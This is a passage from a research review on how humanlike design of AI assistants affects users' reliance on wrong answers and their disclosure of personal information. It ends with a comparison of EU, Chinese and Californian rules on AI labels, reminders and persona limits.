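The two estimates are almost identical, so the experiment gives no reason to think that warmth has a special effect on wrong answers. Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot told them, much like the imaginary persona that raised both rates by 10 points. Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth makes people agree with wrong answers because the second result is statistically significant, while the first narrowly misses significance.

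Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This is consistent with people agreeing with more of its wrong answers, because each question had four options, and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Some of the people whom the warm chatbot misled would have made a different mistake without it.

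Warmth distorted people's reliance on the chatbot, because they agreed more with answers that were no better, but there is no sign that their decisions got worse overall. That result depends on the chatbot being right half the time, which the researchers arranged. If it had been wrong on five questions out of six, the same tendency to agree would probably have made people's decisions worse.

Yazan and colleagues adjusted their estimates for people's trust in chatbots and for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, but they measured both after people had seen the chatbot's answers. Warmth may already have influenced both measures, so adjusting for them could hide part of warmth's effect or bias the estimate of the rest. A plain comparison of the two groups would be easier to interpret.

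### Three advisers with names and faces

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is another of the few experiments varying presentation that report both how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Its 348 participants got advice from several AI models at once. Each participant made 50 predictions about whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again, depending on their group. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, saw the models' predictions and reasons, and then gave a final answer. Each model was right 70% of the time.

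For 88 of the participants, three models appeared with photos, names and a conversational tone. This presentation made the advice seem more useful in some tasks, but on average it did not change people's accuracy or increase the pressure to conform. Only about 29 people did each task with the humanlike panel, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.7 standard deviations.

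The plain panels show what a strong influence looks like. When people's first answer differed from that of most of the three models, this is how often they switched to the majority's answer:

| Task | All three agreed and were right | All three agreed and were wrong | Two of three were right | Two of three were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
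| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

Agreement among the models raised both rates by 22 to 44 points. Each figure averages people's individual rates, some of which rest on only a few cases, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. It was sensible for people to follow a unanimous panel, since models that agree are more likely to be right. But people were hardly any better at resisting the panel when it was wrong. If names and photos had an effect close to this size, it would have been easy to see.

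Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered before seeing the advice, which may be why the study found less influence than Yazan and colleagues did. People who have already committed to an answer can compare the advice with it, so tone may matter less. Yazan's participants saw the chatbot's answer along with the question, which is closer to normal use, since people usually ask an assistant because they don't know the answer.

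### Advisers that get worse

An assistant's reliability can also change over time, and users then have to notice the change. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) reported three experiments in which people received gradually less reliable advice from a computer, an avatar or a person. Trust in the more humanlike advisers declined less as the mistakes accumulated, an effect the researchers called trust resilience. The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain.

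Trust that survives an error can be reasonable. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a user who gives up on it after the first error loses a lot of good advice. In these experiments, however, the advice was getting worse, so people whose trust fell slowly were slow to adjust.

Or people may have expected less of the avatar from the start. One version of the machine heuristic says that people assume computers are almost always accurate. If they do, their trust in a computer starts high and can drop further when it makes mistakes, while an avatar's mistakes surprise them less. A slow decline in trust would then partly reflect modest expectations rather than excessive loyalty. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare the level of trust with the adviser's actual accuracy at each stage, as well as measure how fast trust falls.

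A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, gives less support to the idea. In it, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a person, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations went from always right to always wrong. Trust fell differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Everyone met all four advisers, so people could see that a humanlike adviser could also give bad advice. Someone who uses only one assistant in ordinary life can't make that comparison.

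The opposite prediction, that humanlike machines lose *more* trust when they fail, comes from a theory of betrayal. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* sets out the argument:

1. A name, a gender or a voice leads people to see a machine as able to think and choose for itself.
2. People then place their trust in the machine, whereas with a simple tool they trust whoever designed it.
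3. If the machine lets them down, it feels like a betrayal and not just a fault.
4. People dislike betrayal and anticipate it, so they may be warier of the machine from the beginning.

Under the theory, humanlike cues could also have the opposite effect, because a machine that seems to have a mind may also seem capable and kind. The theory therefore does not predict whether these cues will raise or lower trust overall. No experiment has specifically tested it here, and its first step is doubtful for text assistants, because the cues that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave their chatbot made it seem more human but not more intelligent or conscious.

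Trust resilience and betrayal could both be real, because they concern different kinds of failure. People tend to forgive honest mistakes, such as an adviser getting a foreign word wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Cao and others in which people who saw a chatbot as more human were more forgiving of its errors. But steering users towards a sponsor's product looks deliberate, and a friendly persona might well make that feel worse. Experiments on advice have mostly tested honest mistakes.

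A machine's response to its mistakes may matter as much as how human it looks. When de Visser and colleagues gave their advisers humanlike ways to repair trust, the differences between computer, avatar and person largely disappeared. Repairing trust is good for users if the fault is corrected too, but a developer can add an apology to any assistant without making its next answer more accurate.

### "I'm not sure, but"

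Some humanlike language doesn't make people more likely to accept wrong answers. People often express doubt in the first person, and an assistant that does the same might prompt users to check its answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim et al., 2024) tested this with 404 Americans, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the questions.

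For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw an impersonal version, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers expressed uncertainty, so these phrases gave no clue to which answers were wrong.

The overall figures also give a rough estimate of how often people followed the AI's right answers (*H*) and its wrong answers (*F*). If the AI is right half the time, *H* = *A* + *C* − 50% and *F* = *A* − *C* + 50%, where *A* is the share of questions on which people agreed with the AI and *C* is the share they got right. When the AI expressed no doubt, *A* was 80.9% and *C* was 63.9%, so the estimates are 94.8% for right answers and 67.0% for wrong ones.

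| What people saw | Correct answers | Agreement with right AI answers | Agreement with wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | 83% | 34% |
| AI without doubt | 64% | 95% | 67% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 68% | 96% | 60% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 73% | 98% | 52% |

(People in the first row never saw the AI's answers, so their figures show how often they would have reached the same answer anyway. The averages for *A* and *C* come from a statistical model and not from simple counts, so the last two columns are approximate.)

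People did worse with the AI than without it, probably because they looked things up less often. Without the AI, 93% of answers rested at least partly on the person's own internet search, compared with 19% among people who saw AI answers that contained no expressions of doubt.

First-person doubt brought accuracy almost back to the level of the group without AI, apparently because people rejected more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. This is better than a general loss of trust. The doubt was random and did not indicate which answers were wrong, so people must have found out in some other way. People in this group searched the internet more often when an answer expressed doubt than when it did not.

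The word "I" may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Only first-person doubt changed accuracy and agreement significantly compared with the plain version, but the two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly from each other. The results are therefore stronger evidence for expressing doubt than for expressing it in the first person. Any effect of "I" did not come from making the AI seem more human, since ratings of its human likeness were about the same in all three groups. One participant nevertheless called the AI "he", writing that when it seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time".

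Expressing doubt in the first person made people less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.36 when the doubt was impersonal and 3.25 when the system expressed none. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has some reason to leave out first-person doubt, even if including it would help them.

The benefit also depends on how often the AI was wrong. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, nearly all randomly placed expressions of doubt would fall on correct answers. Users would spend time checking those answers for little gain, and might learn to ignore the expressions of doubt.

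### Distrusted and still believed

Two experiments on memory suggest that an unsettling robot might mislead people as much as other robots do, even if people say they trust it less. In *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained misleading details. A robot that looked human, mechanical or like a blend of the two had supposedly prepared the statement. The researchers expected people to believe the blended robot less, but the robot's appearance did not affect how far the statement misled people, even when the researchers drew attention to how much people trusted it.

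This counts against the idea that eeriness protects users, but only for errors of memory. People may absorb a false detail into their memory of an event without ever consciously deciding whether to believe it. Someone weighing a robot's advice has more opportunity to let distrust affect the decision.

People can also keep using a machine they distrust because they have other reasons to use it. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed turned to AI partly to avoid embarrassment, and one admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should". Heavy use is not the same as following wrong answers, however, and the interviewers did not count how often students adopted a mistake. They judged reliance from the students' preferences and accounts of their habits.

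If students turn to AI because nobody is there to judge them, making it less humanlike would do little to reduce their reliance on it. A more humanlike tutor might even put some of them off by making them feel watched again.

Whether people act on advice they trust also depends on how risky it seems. Reani and colleagues also asked people how risky it would be to follow the financial chatbot's recommendation. People who saw the chatbot as more human were more confident in its competence, and people who were more confident saw less risk. But among people who were equally confident, those who saw the chatbot as more human saw slightly more risk.

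Which tendency was stronger depended on how much people thought they knew about finance. These are the changes in perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, that went with each extra point of perceived human likeness:

| Self-rated financial knowledge | Through confidence in the chatbot's competence | Directly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| High | −0.06 | +0.16 |

The pattern suggests that a humanlike adviser might reduce caution among the people least able to spot bad advice. But the numbers are tiny, and they reflect differences in how people saw the chatbot, not in its design. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the recommendation, and nobody invested any money, so rating the risk lower was not necessarily a mistake.

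Comparing advisers whose advice measurably differs in quality is a better test. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and others in which an extroverted personality led people to trust an AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

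## What people tell a humanlike machine

People have to tell an assistant something about themselves to get useful advice about a rash or a debt. Two accounts make opposite predictions about how humanlike cues affect this self-disclosure.

One account is that people will tell a machine embarrassing things they would hide from other people, because it won't judge them. The students who preferred asking AI to asking a teacher gave this as one of their reasons. If this is right, a face or a warm voice should make people disclose less, because it makes the machine seem more like someone who could judge them. The effect should be largest for shameful subjects and smaller for harmless ones, such as a favourite sport.

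The other account is that people reciprocate, so when a stranger reveals something personal, they tend to reveal something in return. Youngme Moon, who worked with Nass on social responses to computers, found that people also do this with a computer that offers information about itself. If so, people would say more to an assistant that appears to confide in them and sympathise. A name or a picture alone would have little effect, because it gives them nothing to reciprocate.

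Both accounts could be true of the same person. Someone might tell a sympathetic chatbot more about a divorce, but less about their drinking.

### An interviewer with nobody behind it

The best-known evidence for fear of judgment comes from the University of Southern California. For *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had a virtual woman on a screen interview 239 adults about their health. She nodded and smiled, asked questions such as how easily they slept, and said she was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some people that she was fully automated, and the others that a colleague in another room was controlling her like a puppet and could see and hear them.

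People who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of being judged (an average total of 16.5 compared with 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that detects people presenting themselves too favourably (56.3 compared with 59.8). Gratch and colleagues reported the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but their test statistic implies only about 0.4.

People who feel less afraid do not necessarily reveal more, but the team's other paper on the experiment, led by Gale Lucas, reports that observers also rated those who believed they were talking to a computer as more willing to disclose. USC Today described these people as "more honest about their symptoms". That is plausible, but the researchers could not have measured honesty without knowing what symptoms people really had.

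More than a third of the recruits are missing from the analysis, mostly because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. People who doubt what an experimenter tells them may also be more guarded, so the comparison would be biased if more of them were missing from one group than the other.

Everyone talked to the same humanlike figure, and the groups differed only in who they thought was listening. One person in the puppet group complained about the people listening next door: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The experiment therefore shows that people are more at ease when they think nobody is watching, but not that they would open up more to a machine without a face.

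Gratch and colleagues, by contrast, think that a friendly virtual human could combine the privacy of a computer form with the rapport of a conversation, though they did not compare their interviewer with a plain form. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclosed more in computer-administered assessments, which had no face, than in traditional ones, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour.

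A humanlike figure may also bring back the fear of being judged. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients repeatedly used either a virtual human or a text-based system. Over time, patients gave the virtual human more answers that would make them look good, and gave the text-based system fewer. Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that humanlike robots in healthcare can make people ashamed and therefore reluctant to share important information. These findings fit the prediction for humanlike cues better than the 2014 experiment does, because the machines themselves differed.

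### Why people give a machine their card number

Fear of judgment does not explain why people withhold information that isn't embarrassing, such as a card number. They worry about theft, and those who believe in the machine heuristic do not expect a machine to steal their information. In Sundar and Kim's flight-booking experiment, the 160 participants were more willing overall to give their card details to the machine agent than to the human one.

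Believers and non-believers did not differ in what they gave a human, so the belief seems to have raised trust in the machine without lowering trust in people. But the researchers did not assign the belief, and believers may differ from non-believers in other ways, such as how often they shop online.

The experiment compared a machine with a human, not two versions of a machine, so it cannot show whether humanlike cues would remove this advantage. The advantage may not be deserved. A booking system cannot itself decide to steal a card number, but Penn State also reported Sundar's warning that the people who develop and run it could exploit users' faith in machines.

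### Partners that seem to open up

A recent experiment on making friends supports the reciprocity account. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 university students spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers to set questions with an unseen partner. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by real students and others by PaLM 2, an older Google language model that the researchers had prompted to invent six students and answer as them.

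When the questions were personal, students who thought their partner was human felt closer to the AI's invented characters than to the real people. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and social life. The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections* reports that students also disclosed more in return, and that the two sides' levels of disclosure were related. Students who thought they were dealing with an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but still felt some closeness.

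The evidence for reciprocity is only partly experimental, because Kleinert and colleagues randomly assigned the partner but not how much it disclosed. The AI's answers may also have differed from the students' in other ways. Word counts are also a poor measure of sensitivity, since a sentence about missing a friend can score as high as one about an addiction. And because the answers were written in advance, the partner never reacted to anything the students said, so the experiment could test the effect of apparent confiding but not of sympathy.

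Feeling close to a partner may not depend on believing that the partner is human. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (2026), 307 people read answers from a dating profile, all written by a language model. They felt about equally close to the supposed partner whether the profile was labelled human or AI, but felt closer when the answers seemed better and more human. Because they only read the answers, the study does not show what they would have told such a partner.

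When two people exchange secrets, each takes a risk, and each has a reason to protect the other. A language model's story about a difficult childhood is invented and puts nothing at risk, so the exchange doesn't protect the user's secret in the same way.

### Sympathy compared with asking outright

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot's makers want the user's data. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that ran on one of three language models and behaved in one of four ways:

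- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect personal information.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for it throughout the conversation.
- The helpful chatbot dealt with the user's request first and then asked.
- The sympathetic chatbot did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and assured users of confidentiality.

People could talk about whatever they liked and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards. Software counted the personal details in each conversation. Zhan and colleagues also compared some people's answers with their profiles on the recruitment site and confirmed 40 cases where someone had given false details.

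| Chatbot | Personal details disclosed | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Almost none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| Helpful | About as many as direct | High | 17 |
| Sympathetic | Between ordinary and direct | Lower than direct or helpful | 4 |

The paper's abstract calls the social strategy the most effective, but the sympathetic chatbot that used it drew out fewer details than the direct one. People did find the sympathetic chatbot less risky, and they lied to it less. They trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot. None of them reported discomfort, which came up in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot. One person told the direct chatbot's makers that it felt like being "interrogated".

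Someone collecting data may prefer a smaller set of details if more of them are true. In a hypothetical case, a sympathetic chatbot that collects seven details, all true, has one more true detail than a direct chatbot that collects ten, four of them false. Zhan and colleagues did not report how many true details each chatbot collected. Their confirmed cases of lying are also only a rough guide to how much people lied, because the researchers could check only basic facts such as age and country, and people told the ordinary chatbot few of these.

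The helpful and sympathetic chatbots make the fairest comparison, since they differed mainly in social behaviour. Adding that behaviour reduced the number of details people gave, the opposite of what the reciprocity account predicts. The sympathetic chatbot may have asked for fewer details in each question. It asked questions about as often as the others, but people found its questions more relevant to their problem, and a question about someone's job worries collects fewer details than a request for their name, age and city.

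The same chatbot also promised confidentiality, which could have reassured people as well as its sympathy. Such a promise would lower anyone's sense of risk, even on a form. A few people disliked the humanlike behaviour, especially the stories, which they found inauthentic. One asked why the chatbot wanted the information when it was "just an AI".

Having a conversation at all seems to have mattered more than its style. Zhan and colleagues also tried asking for data in a voluntary form before the chat, in exchange for a more personalised experience. Only 24% of people gave any, compared with over 90% of those who talked to one of the three chatbots designed to seek data.

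### A face, a human introduction and an enjoyable voice

Studies that make simpler changes to a chatbot's presentation tend to find that humanlike cues increase disclosure. In a 2020 experiment at the University of Amsterdam, about 230 people used a humanlike chatbot, a machinelike chatbot or a website. The humanlike chatbot seemed more human than the machinelike one. People who saw it as more human were less concerned about privacy, and those who were less concerned disclosed more and were more inclined to follow its recommendation.

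The humanlike chatbot had no such advantage over the website, which people found just as humanlike. Perhaps the machinelike chatbot put people off, and the humanlike one only avoided the problem. On a more explicit set of ratings, the two chatbots and the website did not differ significantly in how human they seemed. *Persuasive agents* (Ischen, 2022), the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, also reports that websites can seem as humanlike as conversational agents. The researchers assigned only which chatbot or website people used, so the links from human likeness to privacy concern to disclosure are correlations.

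A picture alone may lead people to disclose more. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an experiment in which a chatbot appeared with a small stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. People gave broader and deeper information when it had the photo. Neither account predicts this very well. A photo should increase fear of judgment, if it has any effect, and it contains no disclosure for people to reciprocate. People may have been less concerned about privacy, as in the Amsterdam experiment.

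Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human (*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*). According to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, this happened even when people knew the chatbot wasn't human. The introduction may therefore affect people even when they don't believe it, but only 22 people took part.

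Pooling studies could help with such small samples. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) combines 21 quantitative studies to identify what leads people to disclose to health chatbots. Even a reliable average would be hard to apply outside healthcare, though, because patients have reasons to be frank that shoppers don't.

The newest evidence on voice assistants is a survey of 277 users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (October 2026) describes the research, by Andrew Chen and colleagues at the University of Kansas. People who saw their assistant as more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Perceived human likeness had no direct link with perceived risk once the researchers accounted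 for enjoyment.

Chen interprets the results to mean that people who feel comfortable with an assistant "forget about the security risk". However, the survey relied entirely on self-reports and did not vary the assistant's voice. People who worry little about security may enjoy their assistant more for that reason, and may also be readier to see it as a companion. A survey of users would also miss people who were worried enough to give up their assistant. The survey did not measure what people told their assistants or how secure the assistants were, so it cannot show that anyone underestimated the risk.

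Speaking to an assistant could lead people to reveal more for a reason unrelated to how human it sounds. *Trusting in Machines*, a field experiment on typing and talking, builds on research suggesting that people control themselves less when they speak than when they write. If that applies here, people would also reveal more when speaking to an assistant with a flat, robotic voice.

### When telling a machine is a mistake

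These studies differ in what they count as disclosure, how sensitive it was and who people thought would see it:

| Study | Measure | Subject | Supposed audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Fear of judgment, self-presentation | Health and mood | A computer, or an operator next door |
| Sundar and Kim | Willingness to give card details | Payment | A machine or human travel agent |
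| Kleinert and colleagues | Words about self, feelings and social life | Set personal questions | A fellow student or an AI |
| Zhan and colleagues | Number of details | Mostly age, hobbies and country | A chatbot in a research study |

The amount people disclose matters least. Zhan counts a hobby the same as a health condition, although people disclosed hobbies far more often and risked much less by doing so. A humanlike cue that led a few more people to name an illness could do much more harm than one that doubled the number of hobbies people mentioned.

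Who people think is listening matters more, and they were sometimes wrong about it. In 57 of the interviews that Gratch and colleagues kept, a hidden operator chose the virtual woman's replies, but some of the people interviewed believed that no person was involved. Who was really in control made no difference to participants' fear of judgment. A machine can therefore put people at ease even when someone is listening, if they believe no one is.

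More disclosure is therefore not a misjudgment in itself. Suppose someone with depression would gain 20 points from an assistant's advice if they told it about their condition, but would lose 500 if their employer found out. Telling it is worthwhile if the chance of that is below 4%, because 4% of 500 is 20. The person thinks the chance is 6% and says nothing. Then a sympathetic manner makes the assistant seem safer, their estimate falls to 3%, and they tell it.

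If the assistant belongs to a clinic and the real chance is 1%, the expected loss is 5 points and the user was right to speak. If it belongs to a company that sells data and the real chance is 10%, the expected loss is 50 points and speaking was a mistake. The assistant's humanlike manner had the same effect on the user in both cases, but it was not evidence about who could read the conversation, so it gave the user no good reason to change their estimate.

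In healthcare, saying too little is often a more serious error than saying too much. A doctor who doesn't know about a patient's drinking or side effects may choose the wrong treatment. But patients can have good reasons to hold back. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, studied military service members, whose answers on an official health form go into their records. If a friendly virtual interviewer's recordings went into the same records, talking to it would be no safer than filling in the form, even if it felt easier.

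Researchers can look for misjudgments by telling people afterwards who could read their answers and letting them take back any they like. Zhan and colleagues let all participants withdraw their data once they knew the study's purpose, but did not report whether those who had used the sympathetic chatbot withdrew more often. A higher withdrawal rate in that group would be better evidence of misjudgment than the number of details they disclosed.

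## Labels, reminders and limits on humanlike design

If a humanlike presentation misleads people, a developer can show an AI label when the conversation starts, remind users during the conversation that they are talking to a machine, or remove humanlike cues from the design. Labels and reminders leave the cues in place and rely on users to discount them.

### Users who already know

An AI label can correct the belief that an assistant is a person, but few people in the chatbot experiments believed that. In the first of the ten-country experiments, most people rated the chatbot as humanlike although they knew it was an AI. The AI's manner swayed Yazan's participants and the people who read false health claims in a chatty style, even though they already knew they were using an AI and would have learned nothing new from a label.

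Akbulut and colleagues use the early experiments by Nass's team to make a similar point. The failed replication weakens that example, but the chatbot experiments don't depend on it.

A label also gives no information about how often the assistant is right. Someone who reads "You are interacting with an AI system" still has to guess, and the label may raise or lower their trust depending on which version of the machine heuristic they hold.

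Labels may have more effect on how close people feel to a chatbot, but the evidence is mixed. People in Kleinert's friendship experiment felt less close to their partner when they believed it was an AI, but an AI label made little difference to people who read dating profiles.

More specific wording might work better. At the hotel in Japan, a message that robots cannot feel made guests less uneasy about a humanoid receptionist. The message denied a specific trait that the robot's appearance suggested. The experiment was about eeriness, not reliance, but it gives some reason to test a plain AI label against notices about specific weaknesses, such as "this assistant often gets drug doses wrong".

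### When knowing lowers trust

Knowing that an AI is involved can also make people trust too little. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play economic games in pairs for real money. ChatGPT could make the decisions for one player in each pair, who still received the winnings. In the groups with open disclosure, the other player made two choices in each game, one to apply if a person was deciding and one if ChatGPT was.

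| Game | Choice | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | Trusting the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal tempts both players | Cooperating | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt, where cooperation pays only if both do it | Cooperating | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game, where players try to match each other's answer | Giving the most popular answer | 69% | 60% |

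In a fifth game, people also offered a partner less money if ChatGPT would decide whether to accept the offer. Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses, and neither did adapting its decisions to the personality of the player it represented.

Much of this distrust was mistaken. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), ChatGPT usually made cooperative and generous choices, except in the coordination game, where it rarely gave the popular answer.

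Dvorak and colleagues also tested people who knew only that their partner might have handed the decision to ChatGPT. These people played much as others did with a human partner, although they expected delegation, which happened 41% of the time. On an index of how much people's choices benefited the players, those who saw whether their partner had delegated scored 0.71 with a person and 0.63 with ChatGPT. The uncertain players also scored 0.71, but they would have scored about 0.68 if they had weighted those two responses by how often delegation happened.

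Suspecting that a machine was involved therefore had less effect than knowing it. This may be partly because players made one choice for a person and another for ChatGPT, which encouraged them to treat the two differently. Someone who sees a label in ordinary life isn't given that comparison.

The games also tested trust between people when a machine acts for one of them, rather than trust in an assistant's answers, so the results apply most directly to AI agents that negotiate or make bookings for their owners.

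*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a more hopeful result. Its AI agents could communicate with the human players, and those that acted fairly, though not perfectly so, got about as much cooperation as people get from one another. The main findings were the same when players weren't told that the agents were machines. Perhaps labeling an agent as AI lowers trust mostly when people have little else to judge it by.

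### Reminders during use

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night for a year might gradually stop thinking of it as a machine, even if they would still call it one when asked. Reminders are meant for this situation, but the short experiments on chatbots provide little evidence about it because participants had only minutes to forget that they were talking to a machine.

Experiments on warnings about mistakes offer some indirect evidence. Liao and Sundar's warning icon did not lower trust, but clicking a verification button did. Adding first-person expressions of doubt to an AI search engine's answers led people to search the internet more and accept fewer wrong answers. Both results suggest that a warning helps when it leads people to check. A pop-up that repeats "this is an AI" doesn't point them to anything specific to check, and they may soon stop noticing it.

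Reminders could also hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that users who become starkly aware of how one-sided the relationship is may no longer find it satisfying. A lonely person might then go back to their friends, or might lose a comfort and have nothing to replace it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning users of AI companions to different reminders for several months. They would need to measure how much contact users have with other people and how often they follow bad advice, not just whether they remember that the companion is an AI.

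### Taking cues away

Removing a humanlike cue works even if users ignore notices, but the benefit depends on the cue. Removing the name, picture, slang and added sociability from the chatbot in the ten-country experiments would have made it seem less human without changing how much money people sent it. Removing the warmth from Yazan's chatbot would have reduced agreement with right answers about as much as with wrong ones.

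The strongest argument for removing a humanlike cue is that the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm made more mistakes than the originals. Undoing that training would give users better answers even if they trusted the assistant as much as before.

Deciding what counts as a humanlike cue is harder. In *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 30 American technology workers in late 2023. Different workers associated humanlikeness with understanding ordinary phrasing, adapting to the user's tone, being funny, and making the comma errors that people make. A developer can easily remove an assistant's first name, but an assistant that no longer understood ordinary phrasing would be worse at its job. One engineer asked, "How can you even define what it is to be human?" when explaining why guidelines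 were hard to write.

### What the laws require

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act relies mainly on labelling AI. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). An extension for systems that generate synthetic content ended on 2 December, according to *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin.

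Providers must design interactive systems so that people learn, no later than first contact, that they are dealing with an AI. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says this is meant to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

Under Article 50, providers can leave out the label if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the system is an AI. The article doesn't forbid a human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person, but a provider that uses either is more likely to need the label.

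The European Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases. It thinks periodic reminders will probably be needed in riskier cases, such as companions, health and financial advice, and systems that deal with children. It also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks.

AI agents must disclose that they are machines and on whose behalf they are acting. A similar disclosure made people less cooperative in Dvorak's games, and Petrova suggests that such rules might damage trust. These effects don't make disclosure wrong, because people may reasonably want to know who is deciding, even if they earn less when they know.

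China's rules cover fewer services but go further. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. They apply to services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

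The full text is available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's translation. It combines all three remedies:

- **Label.** Providers must tell users that they are interacting with an AI and not a person.
- **Reminders.** If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them prominently that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind them to watch the time, which is a separate message.
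- **Limits on design.** Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. For users of any age, they may not make it a goal to replace social contact or encourage dependence, and they may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent.

The measures restrict the relationship that a service offers and how it uses that relationship, but they do not ban names, faces or voices. They also address what happens to the things people confide, a problem that no AI label can solve. With some exceptions, providers need a user's consent before they give conversations to third parties, and separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from those conversations.

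According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an earlier draft required a reminder at first use or each new login and prohibited services that simulated an elderly user's relatives. The final text contains neither provision.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. An adult who opens an app advertised as an AI companion may therefore see no notice.

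An operator that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI. By default, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. The law also requires measures against sexually explicit material for minors and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It does not restrict a chatbot's name, voice or displays of affection.

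| | AI label | Reminders | Limits on humanlike design |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Unless the AI is obvious | Likely to be necessary in riskier uses | None |
| China, interim measures | Always, for the services covered | At signs of dependence | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, no fostering of dependence |
| California, SB 243, as signed | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Every three hours for known minors | None on name, voice or manner |

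### The dispute over limits

Akbulut and colleagues argue for caution because they think trust and emotional attachment could lead people to give up private information, let an assistant make their decisions, or feel guilty about failing to meet its supposed needs. In the longer term, people might prefer agreeable machines to difficult friends. They call these wider social risks hypothetical and accept that those risks alone cannot guide AI development. But they want developers to justify a humanlike feature before adding it, by weighing its benefits against how likely and how severe the harm would be.

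Some workers in the focus groups had similar concerns about trust. One content manager said that a chatbot's errors are harder to detect because it "just answers like a person". Others described problems beyond assistants. A policy analyst had left a job where she could not keep up with identity documents forged with AI, and a researcher who interviews people remotely said that she now has to prove she is human.

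These accounts show what worried people in the industry in 2023, but they don't measure how often users come to harm. Only four of the 30 people worked on training models. The moderators also asked participants to respond to statements about humanlike AI, including one that it brings more or new risks. A limit on chatbot personas would not address forged documents.

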